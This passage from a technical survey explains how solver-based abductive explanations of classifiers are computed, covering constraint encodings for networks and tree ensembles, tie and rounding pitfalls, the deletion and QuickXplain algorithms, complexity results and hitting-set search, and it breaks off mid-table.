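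Suppose a programmer leaves out the constraints on z. Any amount can then be added to both y1 and s1 without violating the equation. For the input (1, 2), F allows y1 = 5 and s1 = 6, which would put the input in the first class. Even the complete instance no longer entails the prediction, so a program that tries to drop one feature at a time would keep both features.

Wrong bounds can cause the opposite mistake. Solvers often replace the two "if" constraints with plain inequalities, y ≤ M(1 − z) and s ≤ M′z, where M and M′ are upper limits on y and s. The highest value of y1 is 9, at the input (5, 0). If the programmer enters 2 as the limit for y1, F has no solution for any input that makes y1 larger than 2. This rules out every input in the first class, because they all make y1 at least 3. With no counterexamples left, the empty set passes, and the program wrongly reports that the classifier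 always chooses the second class.

F must also include the ranges of the inputs. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) adds them as constraints. If x2 could be −1, x1 = 1 would no longer guarantee the second class. The ranges also make it possible to calculate safe limits. Fischetti and Jo go through the units layer by layer and solve two small problems for each, one to maximize y and one to maximize s. Tight limits make the solver faster.

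Some other parts of a network are easy to encode. Average pooling, which replaces several values with their mean, is already linear. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, needs one extra 0-or-1 variable per value to mark which is largest. F can omit a final softmax layer, which turns the outputs into probabilities, because softmax never changes which output is highest. Smooth curves such as the sigmoid are harder, because a finite set of linear constraints can only approximate them.

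### Trees and forests as clauses

A decision tree is simpler to encode, as Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, describe. Each path to a negative leaf becomes one clause, which is the negation of the conditions along the path. For example, a tree for the five-feature classifier could test a, then b if a is true, and then c, d and e in turn if the result is still open. Six of its paths end in a negative prediction. One of them is "a, not b, c, d, not e", which gives the clause:

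¬a or b or ¬c or ¬d or e

A set of literals guarantees a positive prediction exactly when it contains at least one literal from each of the six clauses. The set {a, b} meets this condition, but {a, c, d} contains no literal from the clause above. The path corresponding to that clause gives a counterexample, in which b and e are false. Checking this condition does not require a solver.

A random forest has many decision trees that each vote for a class. Audemard and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of values guarantees a forest's prediction is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every forest. They also prove that translating a forest into equivalent clauses over the features alone can take more than polynomial space. F therefore needs auxiliary variables for the votes.

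Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, give an example with three trees that vote on whether a patient has heart disease.

| Tree | Votes yes if the patient has | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blocked arteries and chest pain | no |
| 2 | poor circulation and a weight over 75 | no |
| 3 | good circulation and blocked arteries, or poor circulation and chest pain | no |

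The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain, and weighs 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote yes, so the prediction is yes. The encoding turns each path into an implication from its conditions to the tree's vote. Weight needs just one yes/no variable, because the trees only compare it with 75.

A counterexample would need at least two no votes. If n1, n2 and n3 mean that trees 1, 2 and 3 vote no, the clauses "n1 or n2", "n1 or n3" and "n2 or n3" encode this requirement. With blocked arteries and chest pain fixed, trees 1 and 3 vote yes whatever the patient's circulation and weight, so the solver finds no counterexample. Changing either blocked arteries or chest pain alone makes trees 1 and 2 both vote no, so the two features together are the only abductive explanation.

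Listing the combinations in this way is not practical for large forests. To require at least 51 votes out of 100, we would need one clause for every set of 50 trees, or about 10²⁹ clauses. Izza and Marques-Silva instead use a standard construction called a cardinality network, which counts the votes using additional auxiliary variables.

F has to match the program that makes the predictions, which may differ from the textbook version. Izza and Marques-Silva note that the forests in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, average the trees' probabilities instead of counting votes, so they modified the library to match their formula. The two methods can give different predictions. If three trees give "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, a majority vote gives yes, but the average is 0.4, which gives no.

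### Boosted trees and MaxSAT

In a boosted tree model, each tree adds a positive or negative number to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Because these numbers differ in size, F has to express comparisons between weighted sums, which are cumbersome to write in clauses. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by turning each comparison into an optimization problem.

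One example is a model that identifies three species of iris, with two trees per species, trained with XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. One flower has a sepal width of 3.5, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.2. The model's scores are 0.723 for setosa, −0.404 for versicolor and −0.416 for virginica, so it predicts setosa.

The encoding has three parts:

- Each threshold gets a yes/no variable. The trees compare petal length with 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85, so four variables state whether it is below each number. Further clauses keep them consistent, since a length below 2.45 is also below 3.
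- Each leaf gets a variable that is true exactly when the conditions on its path are true.
- Exactly one leaf in each tree is true.

For each rival species, the program then looks for the largest possible value of the rival's score minus setosa's score, given the fixed feature values. If this maximum is negative for both rivals, the fixed values guarantee setosa.

A MaxSAT solver can find this maximum. It takes hard clauses, which must be true, and weighted soft clauses, and it maximizes the total weight of the soft clauses that are true. A leaf that adds 0.3 to a rival's score becomes a soft clause of weight 0.3 that is true if the input reaches the leaf. If the leaf adds 0.3 to setosa's score instead, the soft clause has the same weight but is true if the input does *not* reach the leaf, and the program subtracts 0.3 from the total to compensate.

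If only petal length is fixed, at 1.4, setosa's score stays at 0.723. Versicolor's score can reach at most 0.641 and virginica's stays at −0.416, so petal length guarantees the prediction. If petal length varies instead and every other value is fixed, virginica's score can exceed setosa's by 0.578, so petal length is the only explanation.

### Stating the prediction

For a classifier with two classes, E can be a single literal, such as y or ¬y. With more classes, E is the condition that the predicted class scores higher than every other class. For a neural network with outputs o1, o2 and so on, Gomes and colleagues write this as "oj > oi for every i other than j", where j is the predicted class. The negation of E is that at least one other class scores as high or higher, so a program can run a separate query for each of the other classes. If any query has a solution, the set does not guarantee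 the prediction.

E must also break ties the way the model does. In Izza and Marques-Silva's forests, a tie goes to the class listed first, so a rival listed before the predicted class can change the prediction by matching its votes, while a rival listed after it needs one more vote. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) handles this by including a constant in each rival's constraint. The constant is 1 if the predicted class would win a tie with that rival and 0 otherwise.

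A small error in handling ties can make an insufficient set pass as sufficient. Audemard and colleagues define a forest's prediction as positive only if more than half the trees vote positive, so a tie is negative. But their formula for finding counterexamples requires more than half the trees to vote negative, so it misses ties when the number of trees is even. Suppose a forest has two trees, one that votes positive exactly when a is true and one that votes positive exactly when b is true. If a is true and b is false, the votes tie and the prediction is negative, so {a} is not sufficient for a positive prediction. The formula requires two negative votes, which is impossible when a is true, so it wrongly accepts {a}. Requiring at least half the trees to vote negative fixes this, and makes no difference when the number of trees is odd.

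Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues count every tie as a changed prediction. This choice is cautious because any set of features that passes guarantees the prediction. However, the set may include a feature that is needed only to rule out a tie. The choice also suits mixed-integer solvers, which can search for a rival class with oi ≥ oj but cannot express the strict inequality oi > oj exactly.

Brachman and Levesque's method, which uses a new variable p to stand for the whole prediction, works here too. *ASTERYX* (2022), a tool that explains predictions with a SAT solver, uses such a variable for the majority vote of a forest. F must then include the statement "if the class wins, p is true". Without it, p could be false for every input, so no set would pass the test.

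Regression models predict a number, and requiring exactly the same number is usually too strict. Létoffé and colleagues define E using a tolerance δ, so the new output must differ from the original by at most δ. A program can test this with two queries, one for outputs that are too high and one for outputs that are too low.

The choice of δ can change the explanation. Suppose the second unit of the block above is a regression model, so that its output is x1 + x2 + 1 and the input (1, 2) gives 4. If x1 stays at 1, the output lies between 2 and 7, at most 3 away from the original. If x2 stays at 2, the output lies between 3 and 8, at most 4 away. If neither is fixed, the output lies between 1 and 11, at most 7 away.

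| Tolerance δ | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | {x1 = 1, x2 = 2} |
| From 3 to just below 4 | {x1 = 1} |
| From 4 to just below 7 | {x1 = 1} and {x2 = 2} |
| 7 or more | The empty set |

### What each kind of solver can express

| Solver | What it can express | Suitable models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Clauses over yes/no variables | Decision trees, forests that vote | Weighted sums need large encodings |
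| MaxSAT | Clauses, plus a weighted total to maximize | Boosted trees | Each rival class needs its own run |
| SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) | "And", "or" and "not" applied to linear inequalities, including strict ones | Boosted trees, ReLU networks | Often slow on networks |
| Mixed-integer | Linear constraints over real and whole-number variables, plus a total to maximize | ReLU networks | No strict inequalities, and "or" needs extra variables |

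A mixed-integer solver normally looks for the best solution, but with nothing to maximize, it only checks whether a solution exists, which is all an entailment query requires.

Several kinds of solver can often handle the same model, and the most compact encoding is not always the fastest. For boosted trees trained on 21 datasets, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues found that MaxSAT was faster on average than SMT, even though the MaxSAT encodings had up to 102,611 clauses and the SMT encodings had at most 5,771 constraints. They also found that an SMT solver clearly outperformed a mixed-integer solver on these models, whereas Ignatiev and colleagues had found the reverse for neural networks.

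### Rounding errors

These encodings usually treat the model's arithmetic as exact. But most models use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the computer rounds the result of almost every operation. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the program that makes the predictions.

Even the order of additions can affect the result. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes a checking tool that copies the precision and order of operations of the library that runs the model. One library may add up the trees' outputs and then divide by the number of trees, while another divides each output first. *TreeWalker* (2026) compared XGBoost's scores for 117,096 inputs with correctly rounded sums. The two differed for every input, by at most 0.00004. An error of that size would not affect the iris explanation, where the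 closest competing class scores 0.08 lower, but it could change the result when the scores are closer.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much rounding matters for a related guarantee, that a network's prediction stays the same for all inputs within a certain distance of the original. He used a formally verified certifier that computes exactly but assumes the network does too. On three normally trained image classifiers, he found false guarantees only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. At the distances normally used, between 0.141 and 0.3, he found none for the test images.

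Murray then altered the networks. In the one that recognizes handwritten digits, he added a million to each unit in the last hidden layer and canceled this out in the next layer. This would change almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy barely fell, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On a similarly altered network for color photographs, 7.9% of the guarantees were false.

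Abductive explanations based on exact arithmetic have the same weakness. They may be more exposed to it, because a program that drops features for as long as the prediction holds can end with a set that only just guarantees the prediction. Murray's solution is to calculate an upper bound on the rounding error and require the predicted class's score to exceed the others by more than that bound. For an abductive explanation, E would become "oj > oi + ε", where ε bounds the rounding error for every input that matches the explanation. Some explanations would then need more features.

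Another approach is to verify the floating-point code itself, but current tools do this poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 problems. In the basic configuration, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 problems, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. The problem is easier for quantized networks, which use only whole-number arithmetic. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode the exact behavior of such networks as mixed-integer constraints.

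The solver can make rounding errors too. Many SMT solvers use exact fractions for linear constraints, but mixed-integer solvers generally use floating-point numbers and accept small violations. For example, a solver might accept z = 0.00001 as zero. If the limit M′ in the constraint s ≤ M′z is 100,000, s can be as high as 1 when it should be 0. The unit's output y can also be 1 too high, and the solver may return a counterexample that the real network would never produce. With M′ = 10, the error would be at most 0.0001.

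## Finding one subset-minimal explanation

Once we can test any set of feature values with a solver, we need a way to choose which sets to test. The usual choice is the deletion algorithm, which Ignatiev and colleagues applied to machine learning models and which *Slice and Explain* (2026) still describes for neural networks. It starts from the whole instance, which always guarantees its own prediction, and goes through the literals one at a time:

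- Take the literal out of the current set, and ask the solver for an input that matches the remaining literals but gets a different prediction.
- If there is no such input, leave the literal out.
- If there is one, put the literal back.

After one pass, the literals that remain form a subset-minimal explanation. The algorithm makes one query per literal, so the five-feature example takes five queries regardless of the order in which the literals are tested.

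| Query | From a to e: set tested | Result | From e to a: set tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {b, c, d, e} | drop a | {a, b, c, d} | drop e |
| 2 | {c, d, e} | drop b | {a, b, c} | drop d |
| 3 | {d, e} | keep c | {a, b} | drop c |
| 4 | {c, e} | keep d | {a} | keep b |
| 5 | {c, d} | keep e | {b} | keep a |

The first order gives {c, d, e} and the second gives {a, b}. In this example, the result depends only on which literal is dropped first. Dropping a or b first rules out {a, b}, so the algorithm ends with {c, d, e}. Dropping c, d or e first leads to {a, b}, so 72 of the 120 possible orders find the shorter explanation.

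The algorithm is much older than its use on classifiers. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, trace its use on inconsistent constraints to Chinneck and Dravnieks (1991). They add that Leslie Valiant used the same general method in 1984, and that some authors find it in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) credits its use in abduction to Selman and Levesque (1990).

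### Why one pass is enough

Once the algorithm has put a literal back, it never needs to test that literal again, even after removing others. It puts back a literal l when the solver finds a counterexample, an input that matches every other literal in the current set but gets a different prediction. From then on the algorithm only removes literals, so the same counterexample matches every literal in the final set except l. Without l, the final set would therefore no longer guarantee the prediction.

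The final set of literals guarantees the prediction, because the algorithm accepts a removal only if the prediction is still guaranteed. Removing any literal from this set would break the guarantee, because the algorithm tried removing each one and had to put it back. Removing several at once would therefore fail too.

In the run from a to e, for example, the solver could return the input in which only d and e are true, which shows that c must be kept. That input still matches {d, e} at the end of the run, so {d, e} is not enough to guarantee the prediction.

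The proof relies on monotonicity: if a set of the instance's literals guarantees the prediction, it still does when more of the instance's literals are added. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) proves this property for a family of solver tests. It holds because if some constraints have no common solution, adding more constraints cannot create one.

Tests based on probability can lack this property. Suppose a classifier predicts positive unless a is true and b is false, and both are true in the instance. Suppose also that each feature is true half the time, independently of the other, and that we accept any set that makes a positive prediction at least 70% likely. The probability is 75% with nothing fixed, 50% with only a fixed and 100% with b fixed. If the algorithm tries removing b first, {a} fails the test, so the algorithm keeps b. It then removes a and stops at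 {b}, even though the empty set would have passed.

### Why each query can be hard

Even several hundred queries would be practical if each were quick, but a single query can be as hard as satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes every clause in a given list true. No known method solves SAT quickly for every list.

For any list of clauses, a ReLU network with one hidden unit per clause can give a positive prediction exactly when all the clauses are true. If the network gives a negative prediction for some input, the empty set guarantees that prediction exactly when no assignment makes all the clauses true. A fast way to test whether a set guarantees a prediction, for every network, would therefore also solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

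The known polynomial-time method for prime implicants avoids this difficulty because it works on formulas that are already conjunctions of clauses. After removing any clause that is always true, such as "a or not a", the deletion algorithm can test each set by checking that it contains a literal from every clause, as with the clauses of a decision tree.

F → E is generally not in this form. To turn its "not F" part into clauses, we would have to pick one literal from each clause of F, in every possible combination, and negate them. The ten clauses for the five-feature example give 4,608 combinations. These simplify to only six clauses, but each additional three-literal clause in F triples the number of combinations before simplification.

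A set of literals is a subset-minimal explanation exactly when no counterexample matches the whole set but, for each literal, some counterexample matches all the others. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that checking this for random forests is complete for Dᵖ, a complexity class for problems that combine a "no solution exists" condition with a "some solution exists" condition.

They also stress that a problem that is hard in the worst case may not be hard in practice. In experiments on random forests, solver-based explanation was faster than Anchors, which offers no guarantee. But they wrote in 2022 that efficient solutions had still not been found for neural networks and Bayesian networks.

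### Models with an easy test

For some kinds of model, such as monotone classifiers, the test takes polynomial time and needs no solver. In a monotone classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) shows that two runs of the classifier are enough to test each feature. One run sets every free feature to its lowest possible value, and the other sets them all to their highest. If both runs give the same class, every input in between gets that class too.

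In their example, a classifier predicts a student's grade from four marks, each between 0 and 10. The score is the higher of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional project. A score of at least 9 earns an A. One student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for the project, which gives a score of 9.5 and an A.

| Feature tried | Lowest input (quiz, exam, homework, project) | Grade | Highest input | Grade | Result |
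|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0) | C | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | keep |
| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0) | E | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | keep |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 0) | A | drop |
| Project | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 10) | A | drop |

The quiz and exam marks are therefore an explanation of the A grade. The method runs the classifier only eight times and doesn't need a formula for the model, but someone still has to establish that the classifier is monotone.

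The five-feature classifier is also monotone, since changing a feature from false to true never turns a positive prediction negative. To test {a, b}, we run the classifier once with a and b true and the other features false. The prediction is positive, so {a, b} is enough. We can skip the other run because its input is the instance itself, whose prediction we already know.

A similar test works for a linear classifier, which sums a weighted contribution from each feature. We give each free feature the value that counts most against the prediction and check whether the prediction stays the same. We can choose these values separately because one feature's contribution does not depend on the others. Marques-Silva and colleagues cite earlier work that gives polynomial-time algorithms for linear and naive Bayes classifiers.

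A decision tree requires only the clause check described earlier, that the fixed values contradict at least one condition on every path to a different prediction. Marques-Silva applies the same test to a regression tree, checking every path whose output differs from the original by more than the tolerance.

The path that an input follows through a decision tree often contains unnecessary conditions, so it may not be a subset-minimal explanation. In the tree for the five-feature classifier, an input with only b false follows a path with five conditions, but the values of c, d and e alone guarantee the prediction. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, experiments with trees built by leading training programs often found unnecessary conditions in more than 80% of the paths.

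### Using fewer queries

The number of queries matters when each one is slow. Labbaf and colleagues ran VeriX on images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, using networks with the same hidden layers. VeriX makes one query per pixel, so the smallest images take 100 queries and the largest take 2,500. Labbaf and colleagues say their own method scaled better with image size because it needs only one query in total.

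QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, saves queries by testing whole groups of literals. Rodler (2020) wrote a step-by-step account and a proof of correctness because, in his experience, people struggle to see why it works. The main steps are:

- Split the literals into two halves and test whether the first half is enough by itself. If it is, drop the second half.
- If it is not, find a minimal part of the second half that is enough together with the first half.
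- Keep that part fixed, and find a minimal part of the first half that completes it.

Each search for a minimal part repeats the same steps on a smaller list, with the literals already fixed included in every test.

In the five-feature example, suppose QuickXplain's first group is {a, b} and its second is {c, d, e}. One query shows that {a, b} is enough, which removes three literals at once. Two more show that neither a nor b is enough alone, so the algorithm finishes after three queries, compared with five for deletion. If {c, d, e} is the first group instead, one query removes a and b, but QuickXplain needs four more to confirm that c, d and e are all necessary, so it uses five queries, the same as deletion.

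The saving depends on the length of the explanation. If it has k of the instance's n literals, QuickXplain needs about 2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k queries in the worst case. For an image with 784 pixels:

| Pixels in the explanation | QuickXplain, worst case | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 146 | 784 |
| 100 | about 794 | 784 |
| 501 | about 1,649 | 784 |

Other methods have the same trade-off. *Extracting MUCs from Constraint Networks* compares three ways to find a minimal set of constraints that have no common solution. Finding a subset-minimal explanation is the same task if the constraints are the instance's literals and we always include F and the negation of E. Deletion needs a number of queries proportional to n. A constructive method, which starts from nothing and adds constraints, needs up to about n × k. A method based on binary search needs about k × log n, which is fewer than deletion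 needs only if k is small.

Many SAT solvers can report which of the fixed literals they used to prove that there is no counterexample. The algorithm can then drop the rest without testing them. In the run from a to e, the first query tests {b, c, d, e}. The solver's proof might use only c, d and e, in which case the algorithm can drop b immediately.

The deletion algorithm can also start from a smaller set than the whole instance. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a solver can check an explanation from a heuristic method such as Anchors and then shorten it. If the explanation passes the check, the algorithm only needs to try deleting the literals in it.

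### The experiments on neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues first tested the deletion algorithm on 12 small datasets with 9 to 32 features. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. With a mixed-integer solver, the average time per explanation was less than a second on every dataset. The average explanation length ranged from 28.5% to 86.7% of the features, depending on the dataset, with a mean of 60.5%. On one dataset with 14 features, explanations ranged from a single feature to all 14.

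Ignatiev and colleagues also trained four neural networks on the congressional voting records and explained the prediction for one Republican. The explanations had three to five votes, compared with nine for the Bayesian network classifier of Shih and colleagues. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalize better. But the length of an explanation depends on the classifier, so the comparison shows only that fewer votes were enough to determine these networks' predictions, not that either explanation method is better.

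A harder test used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, giving 784 features. The networks had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and distinguished between only two digits, such as 1 and 3, or 1 and 7.

A mixed-integer solver on a laptop took 52.86 seconds on average to find one explanation, or about 0.07 seconds per pixel. The SMT solvers produced no explanation for any image within an hour. No solver found a smallest explanation within an hour either.

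The explanations contained 63.92% of the pixels on average, or about 501 of 784, and the reported averages ranged from 46.4% to 80.3%. For explanations of that length, QuickXplain needs about twice as many queries as deletion in the worst case. Such explanations are too long to read as a list, so Ignatiev and colleagues displayed them as colored pixels on the original image.

The colored pixels depended heavily on the order in which the program tried to remove pixels. It first went from the top left corner to the bottom right. For a 1 and a 3, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom, because by the time it reached the bottom, those pixels were needed to rule out the other digit. Ignatiev and colleagues call this result perfectly correct logically but concede that it gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit.

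They then tried two other orders. One tried to remove the pixels farthest from the center first, since the important parts of an image are usually near the middle. The other started with dark pixels, to keep the light ones that form the digit. Even so, none of the explanations for the 1 followed its shape exactly. A 1 often fits inside the area that a 3 covers, so an explanation also has to fix some background pixels to rule out a 3.

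### Choosing an order

The order sets a strict priority among the literals. At each step, the algorithm drops the literal if the remaining set still contains an explanation, however long. In the five-feature example, trying to drop the literal *a* first removes it but leads to an explanation with three literals instead of two. Literals we would rather see in the explanation should therefore be tried late.

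The algorithm can return any explanation, given a suitable order of the literals. If we put the explanation's literals last, the algorithm first drops all the others, because the remaining set still contains the explanation, and then keeps the rest. Such an order would also find a smallest explanation, but we would have to know that explanation already to construct the order.

For images, a common choice is to order pixels by their estimated effect on the output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares several orders on MNIST. One used the output's sensitivity to each pixel, and another used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Both gave smaller explanations than going through the pixels in sequence. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also found that the order affects explanation size. The explanation is correct even if the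 estimates are inaccurate, because the solver still tests every removal. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) needs no order, but its explanations may be larger than minimal ones.

When queries are fast, we can also run the algorithm with several orders and compare the results. Random orders tend somewhat toward short explanations, because the algorithm is more likely to drop a literal from a long one early. In the five-feature example, a random order finds {a, b} 60% of the time.

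Whoever chooses the order can also influence which reasons an applicant sees. Under Liu and Lorini's loan classifier, an employed man who owns property has two explanations for his acceptance: employment plus sex, and employment plus ownership. A bank could hide the role of sex from him by always trying to remove that feature first, which would produce the second explanation. It could not hide the role of sex from Alice, because the only explanation for her rejection includes it.

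Putting sex last does not guarantee that the algorithm returns an explanation containing it, even when one exists. Suppose the explanations of a decision are {sex, age} and {income}. If the algorithm tries to remove age, then income, then sex, it drops age, keeps income and drops sex. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that deciding whether a feature occurs in any explanation takes polynomial time for decision trees. For classifiers written as a disjunction of terms, this problem is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is probably harder than any single entailment query.

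## Finding a smallest explanation

Because the deletion algorithm only removes literals, one early removal can prevent it from finding the shortest explanation, as happened in the five-feature example when it dropped feature a first. Suppose a classifier gives a positive prediction if x1 is true or if x2 to x100 are all true, and all 100 features are true in the instance. The value of x1 is enough by itself, but if the algorithm tries to drop x1 first, it returns the other 99 values. Running the algorithm in several orders makes a needlessly long explanation less likely, but does not prove that the shortest result is a smallest explanation, because there may be a shorter one that none of the orders found.

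### Why the problem is harder

To find a smallest explanation, we need to determine, for different values of k, whether there is a set of at most k of the instance's literals such that every input that matches them gets the same prediction. This question has two alternating quantifiers, "there is" followed by "every". The deletion algorithm has to check the "every" part only once per literal, but a search for a smallest explanation may have to check it for a huge number of sets. An image with 784 pixels has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten pixels.

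A yes-or-no question is in the complexity class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that we can check quickly. SAT is in NP because an assignment that satisfies all the clauses proves a "yes". A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. For all the models considered here, the question of whether a given set guarantees a prediction is in coNP, because a single counterexample proves a "no".

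The question about k fits neither description. Someone could prove a "yes" by showing us the set, but checking it would require answering a coNP question. The question about k therefore belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains the problems that would be in NP if we could consult a perfect SAT solver in a single step, and researchers strongly believe it is larger than NP.

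Solvers for formulas with alternating quantifiers are much weaker than SAT solvers. In *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016) built a method around such a solver, but it solved none of the 1,642 abduction problems they tried it on.

### How hard it is for each kind of model

A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Eiter and Gottlob proved in 1995 that logic-based abduction is Σ₂ᵖ-complete (recounted in *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions*). Even deciding whether an observation has any explanation is this hard. *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt, 2025) shows that exhaustive search is close to the best possible method for many abduction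 problems, if a standard conjecture about SAT is true.

These results do not establish how hard the problem is for predictions. In general abduction, finding any explanation can be hard because hypotheses can contradict the background theory. The whole instance always explains a prediction, so the only difficulty is finding an explanation within the size limit.

Christopher Umans studied a problem much closer to ours. Given a disjunction of terms, one of its implicants and a number k, the problem is to decide whether the implicant contains another implicant with at most k literals. Umans proved that this is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and that approximating the shortest length to within a factor of nᵟ is just as hard, where n is the size of the formula and δ is some positive constant.

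Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used Umans's problem to prove the same completeness result for ReLU networks. They also considered two simpler kinds of model, all with yes/no features:

| Model | Is this set enough? | Is there a set of at most k literals that is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
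| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Bassan and colleagues report similar hardness results for tree ensembles. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest size for neural networks or tree ensembles. Their theorem concerns probabilistic explanations, but the same conclusion holds for strict ones. If a network gives every input the same prediction, the smallest explanation is the empty set, which has size zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. An algorithm with such a guarantee would therefore have to return the empty set for these networks, so its output would reveal whether a network's prediction ever changes. Determining this for networks built from a list of clauses amounts to solving SAT.

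**Linear classifiers.** A smallest explanation is easy to find for a linear classifier. To check whether a set of fixed features guarantees the prediction, we give every free feature the value that counts most against the prediction and compute the score. Fixing a feature at its actual value improves this worst-case score by the same amount, called its gain, regardless of which other features are fixed. We therefore start with no features fixed and fix them in order of decreasing gain until the worst-case score gives the original prediction.

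For example, suppose the score is 5x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 + x4 − 6, each feature lies between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0 is positive. In the instance, all four features are 1. The worst-case score starts at −6 and the gains are 5, 3, 2 and 1, so fixing x1 and x2 raises it to 2. No single feature has a gain of at least 6, so {x1, x2} is a smallest explanation. Deletion in the order x1 to x4 would drop x1 and return the other three. The m features with the largest gains raise the worst-case score at least as much as any other m features, so if fixing them leaves it below 0, no set of m features is an explanation.

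Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, extend this method to linear classifiers that decline to decide when the score lies between two thresholds. For a positive or negative prediction, sorting the gains is still enough, and the time grows only slightly faster than the number of features. (Their definition of the classifier treats a score exactly on a threshold as undecided, whereas their stopping test treats it as decided, so the test should be strict.)

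When the classifier declines to decide, an explanation must keep the score between the lower and upper thresholds, and the greedy method can fail to find the smallest one. Suppose we need to lower the highest possible score by 5 and raise the lowest possible score by 5. Fixing feature A moves both by 3, fixing B lowers only the highest by 5, and fixing C raises only the lowest by 5. Feature A has the largest total effect, but the smallest explanation is {B, C}. Fernandes and Rocha therefore use an integer program, with one 0-or-1 variable per feature and two constraints. Such programs are NP-hard, but theirs averaged 0.17 seconds on images with 784 pixels. An older method that finds only subset-minimal explanations took 65 seconds, mainly because it solves a separate linear program for each pixel.

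Barceló and colleagues prove the result for decision trees by starting from a known hard problem. Given points joined by arrows that form no cycles, we have to choose at most k points so that every other point has an arrow from a chosen one. They build a tree with one feature per point, and an instance in which every feature is true. The tree tests the features one at a time, testing each point's feature before those of the points with arrows to it. At the first point whose feature is false, the tree gives a positive prediction only if at least one point with an arrow to that point has a true feature.

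A set of features guarantees the positive prediction exactly when the matching points solve the original problem. If some point outside the set has no arrow from the set, we can make its feature false, along with the features of all points that have arrows to it, which makes the prediction negative. Otherwise, the first false feature that the tree finds always matches a point with an arrow from a point whose feature we have fixed as true, so the prediction stays positive.

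The tree for the five-feature classifier shows what kind of search remains when checking is easy. As explained earlier, a set is enough if it contains a literal from the clause for each negative path. The literals in those six clauses that are true of the instance are:

{a, c}, {a, d}, {a, e}, {b, c}, {b, d}, {b, e}

A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. The smallest explanation of a tree's prediction is a smallest hitting set for a list like this one. Here it is {a, b}.

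### The hitting-set algorithm

A neural network does not come with such a list, and the full list can be exponentially long. The hitting-set algorithm builds only as much of it as it needs. Ignatiev and colleagues adapted it for machine learning from the 2016 work on abduction. It starts with an empty list and repeats these steps:

- Find a smallest set of the instance's literals that hits every set on the list. This is the candidate.
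- Ask the solver for an input that matches the candidate but gets a different prediction.
- If there is no such input, return the candidate.
- If there is one, add a new set to the list, made up of the instance's literals that are false in this counterexample.

The first step is an optimization problem that a MaxSAT solver can handle. Each set on the list becomes a hard clause, such as "a or c", and each literal gets a soft clause that favors leaving it out.

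Every explanation must hit every set on the list. If a candidate contained none of the literals that are false in a counterexample, the counterexample would match the candidate and still get a different prediction, so the candidate would not be an explanation.

The first candidate to pass is therefore a smallest explanation. Suppose h passes, and let S be any explanation. Then S hits every set on the list, and h is a smallest set that does, so h has no more literals than S. A failed candidate shares no literal with the set that its counterexample adds to the list, so the algorithm never proposes it again. Since there are only finitely many candidates, the search always ends.

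In the five-feature example, suppose that the solver always returns the counterexample in which every feature outside the candidate is false, and that ties between candidates go to the one that comes first alphabetically.

| Query | Candidate | True in the counterexample | Set added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
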